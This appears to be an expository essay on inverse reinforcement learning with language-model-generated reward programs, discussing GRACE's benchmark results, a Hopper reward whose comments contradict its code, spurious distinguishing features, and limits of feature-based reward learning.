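| Robot | Trained on the true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GAIL, 10 demonstrations | GAIL, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 1,902 | 2,056 |
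| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 790 | 1,982 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 3,871 | 5,521 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 4,772 | 6,521 |

Sapora and colleagues write that GRACE consistently matches or beats the baselines, but on Humanoid it clearly does worse than GAIL with 200 demonstrations. They suspect the language model handles long arrays of numbers poorly. On the other three robots, GRACE's lead over GAIL with 200 demonstrations is small compared with the variation between runs. GRACE is still impressive for a method that needs no gradient to fit the reward, although it took about 2,000 calls to the language model per task.

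The gap is much larger in BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles with instructions such as "open the red door". When one reward covered many tasks, policies trained on GRACE's program succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 31% for GAIL and 95% for the true reward. GRACE used eight expert trajectories per task and GAIL used 2,000. However, GRACE's program was given a table listing the type and colour of the object in each cell, while GAIL's network was given only pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of writing the reward as code.

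Some of the programs are easy to read and criticise. One rewards an agent for setting a timer on a phone. It returns 100 if the digits on the screen match the requested time, and less than 1 otherwise, with partial credit for opening the timer tab and entering the first digits correctly. Anyone who reads it can see that it gives full reward even if the agent never starts the timer, and that it defaults to one minute if the request contains no digits. If someone asked for "half an hour", the program would therefore give full reward for a one-minute timer. To find such a mistake in a network, somebody would have to think of testing that phrase.

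Other mistakes are omissions. In a task that requires opening two doors in order, GRACE often produced a reward that ignored the order. In a task that requires moving two balls to particular rooms, it sometimes produced one for picking them up and dropping them anywhere. A reader who knows the instructions could notice both errors and add examples of the wrong behaviour. The researchers say that adding such examples easily fixes the errors.

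### Reading the Hopper reward

The printed reward for Hopper, a one-legged robot that hops forwards, is harder to understand, though it consists of simple arithmetic on numbered state variables. Leaving out the comments, it amounts to

R = −g(s₀) − g(s₁) + h(s₅) − max(0, s₂) − max(0, s₃) − max(0, s₄) − max(0, s₆) − max(0, s₇) − max(0, s₁₀),

where g(s) is 2s for positive s and 2.5|s| for negative s, and h(s) is 3s for positive s and s for negative s.

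The comments explain these terms by where the expert's values usually lie. According to the comments, variables 0 and 1 are typically negative for the expert and often positive for the learner, and negative values receive a strong bonus. But the code adds twice the negative value, which is a penalty. A later line, meant to avoid rewarding negative values too much, subtracts another half a point per unit.

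| Variable 0 | Reward if the comments were right | Reward the code gives |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | −2 − 0.5 = −2.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 |

The program therefore penalises negative values more than positive ones, the opposite of what is written in the comments. A careful reader can find this error, which gives the program an advantage over a network. But someone who trusts the comments will misunderstand the reward. Good performance doesn't rule out such an error, since policies trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards scored nearly as well as those trained on the true reward.

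Even with the sign corrected, the aim would be unclear. Variable 5 is forward speed in the simulator's usual numbering, so a reader with the manual can recognise one sensible goal. But the program contains no such reason for penalising positive values of the six variables at the end of the formula. Its comment describes large positive values as a "learner indicator", meaning they help identify the learner's states.

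An expert and a learner can differ in ways the expert doesn't care about. Suppose the expert wants to stay upright and the early learners all fall forwards. A program that penalises leaning forwards separates the two groups perfectly. If the learners had fallen backwards, a program that penalises leaning backwards would have scored just as well, although the expert's aim was the same. Adding new trajectories from the learner reduces this problem, since a learner that exploits the first program by leaning backwards will provide examples of that failure. The researchers added new trajectories ten times for the walking robots.

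The search setup probably also contributed. They gave the language model no description of the environment, to keep the comparison with other methods fair. On these robots, it relied on statistics such as the mean and spread of each variable for the expert and the learner. In the timer task, however, the inputs included labels such as "Timer" and "Pause", and the goals in the program are recognisable. How well the code explains the objective depends heavily on whether the inputs already have meaningful names.

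Naming the features would not fully solve the problem. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learn a reward for chatbots that depends on a small set of features of each response. A simple classifier sets the weights by separating expert answers from the chatbot's own. Using this reward to choose among answers improved performance, and so did training on it. But if length were one of the features, a large weight on it could mean that the experts value long answers, or only that the chatbot currently writes short ones.

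Sapora and colleagues call their rewards "inherently interpretable" but report no test with readers. One could show people a program and two new trajectories, ask which trajectory the reward scores higher, and compare their accuracy with that of people who see only examples of the reward's output. The FERL study asked participants whether they thought the robot had learned the correct feature. Their confidence tended to rise after they saw plots of what they had taught, but the study did not ask them to predict the robot's behaviour.

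### Terms that nobody proposes

Participants in the FERL experiments were told which features to teach, so the results show that people can convey a feature they have in mind, but not that they can work out which one is missing. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* assumes that someone who has just corrected a robot knows what she was correcting. This is reasonable when she is correcting how close the robot comes to a laptop. It is much less reasonable for the cost functions behind human arm movements, because people can't report how much they care about joint acceleration. Even a preference people are aware of can be hard to teach this way. The paper gives the example of comfort, which may be too abstract for people to know how to demonstrate.

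A language model can help with wishes that are too obvious to mention. ALGAE would have a good chance of restoring the collision term that the F ranking dropped from the delivery robot's reward. Without that term, the computed route might go through the glass door, and a language model that compared this route with the expert's would probably name the door.

Peng and colleagues state that their method works only when the language model's predictions agree with what the person wants, so it can fail when someone wants something unusual. But unusual wishes are part of the reason to infer objectives from behaviour.

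Suppose a language model is given a map that shows shops but no trees, and is used to explain why the walker took route E instead of D. It might generate the explanation that he likes to pass a bakery on E, and IRL would then give the bakery a positive weight. The new term explains the choice perfectly, just as an invented lake view could explain where the camper pitched her tent. The error may be harder to notice than a meaningless polynomial, because a bakery is the kind of reason people expect. To test it, the analyst could offer the walker a sunny route past a bakery and an equally long shady route without one.
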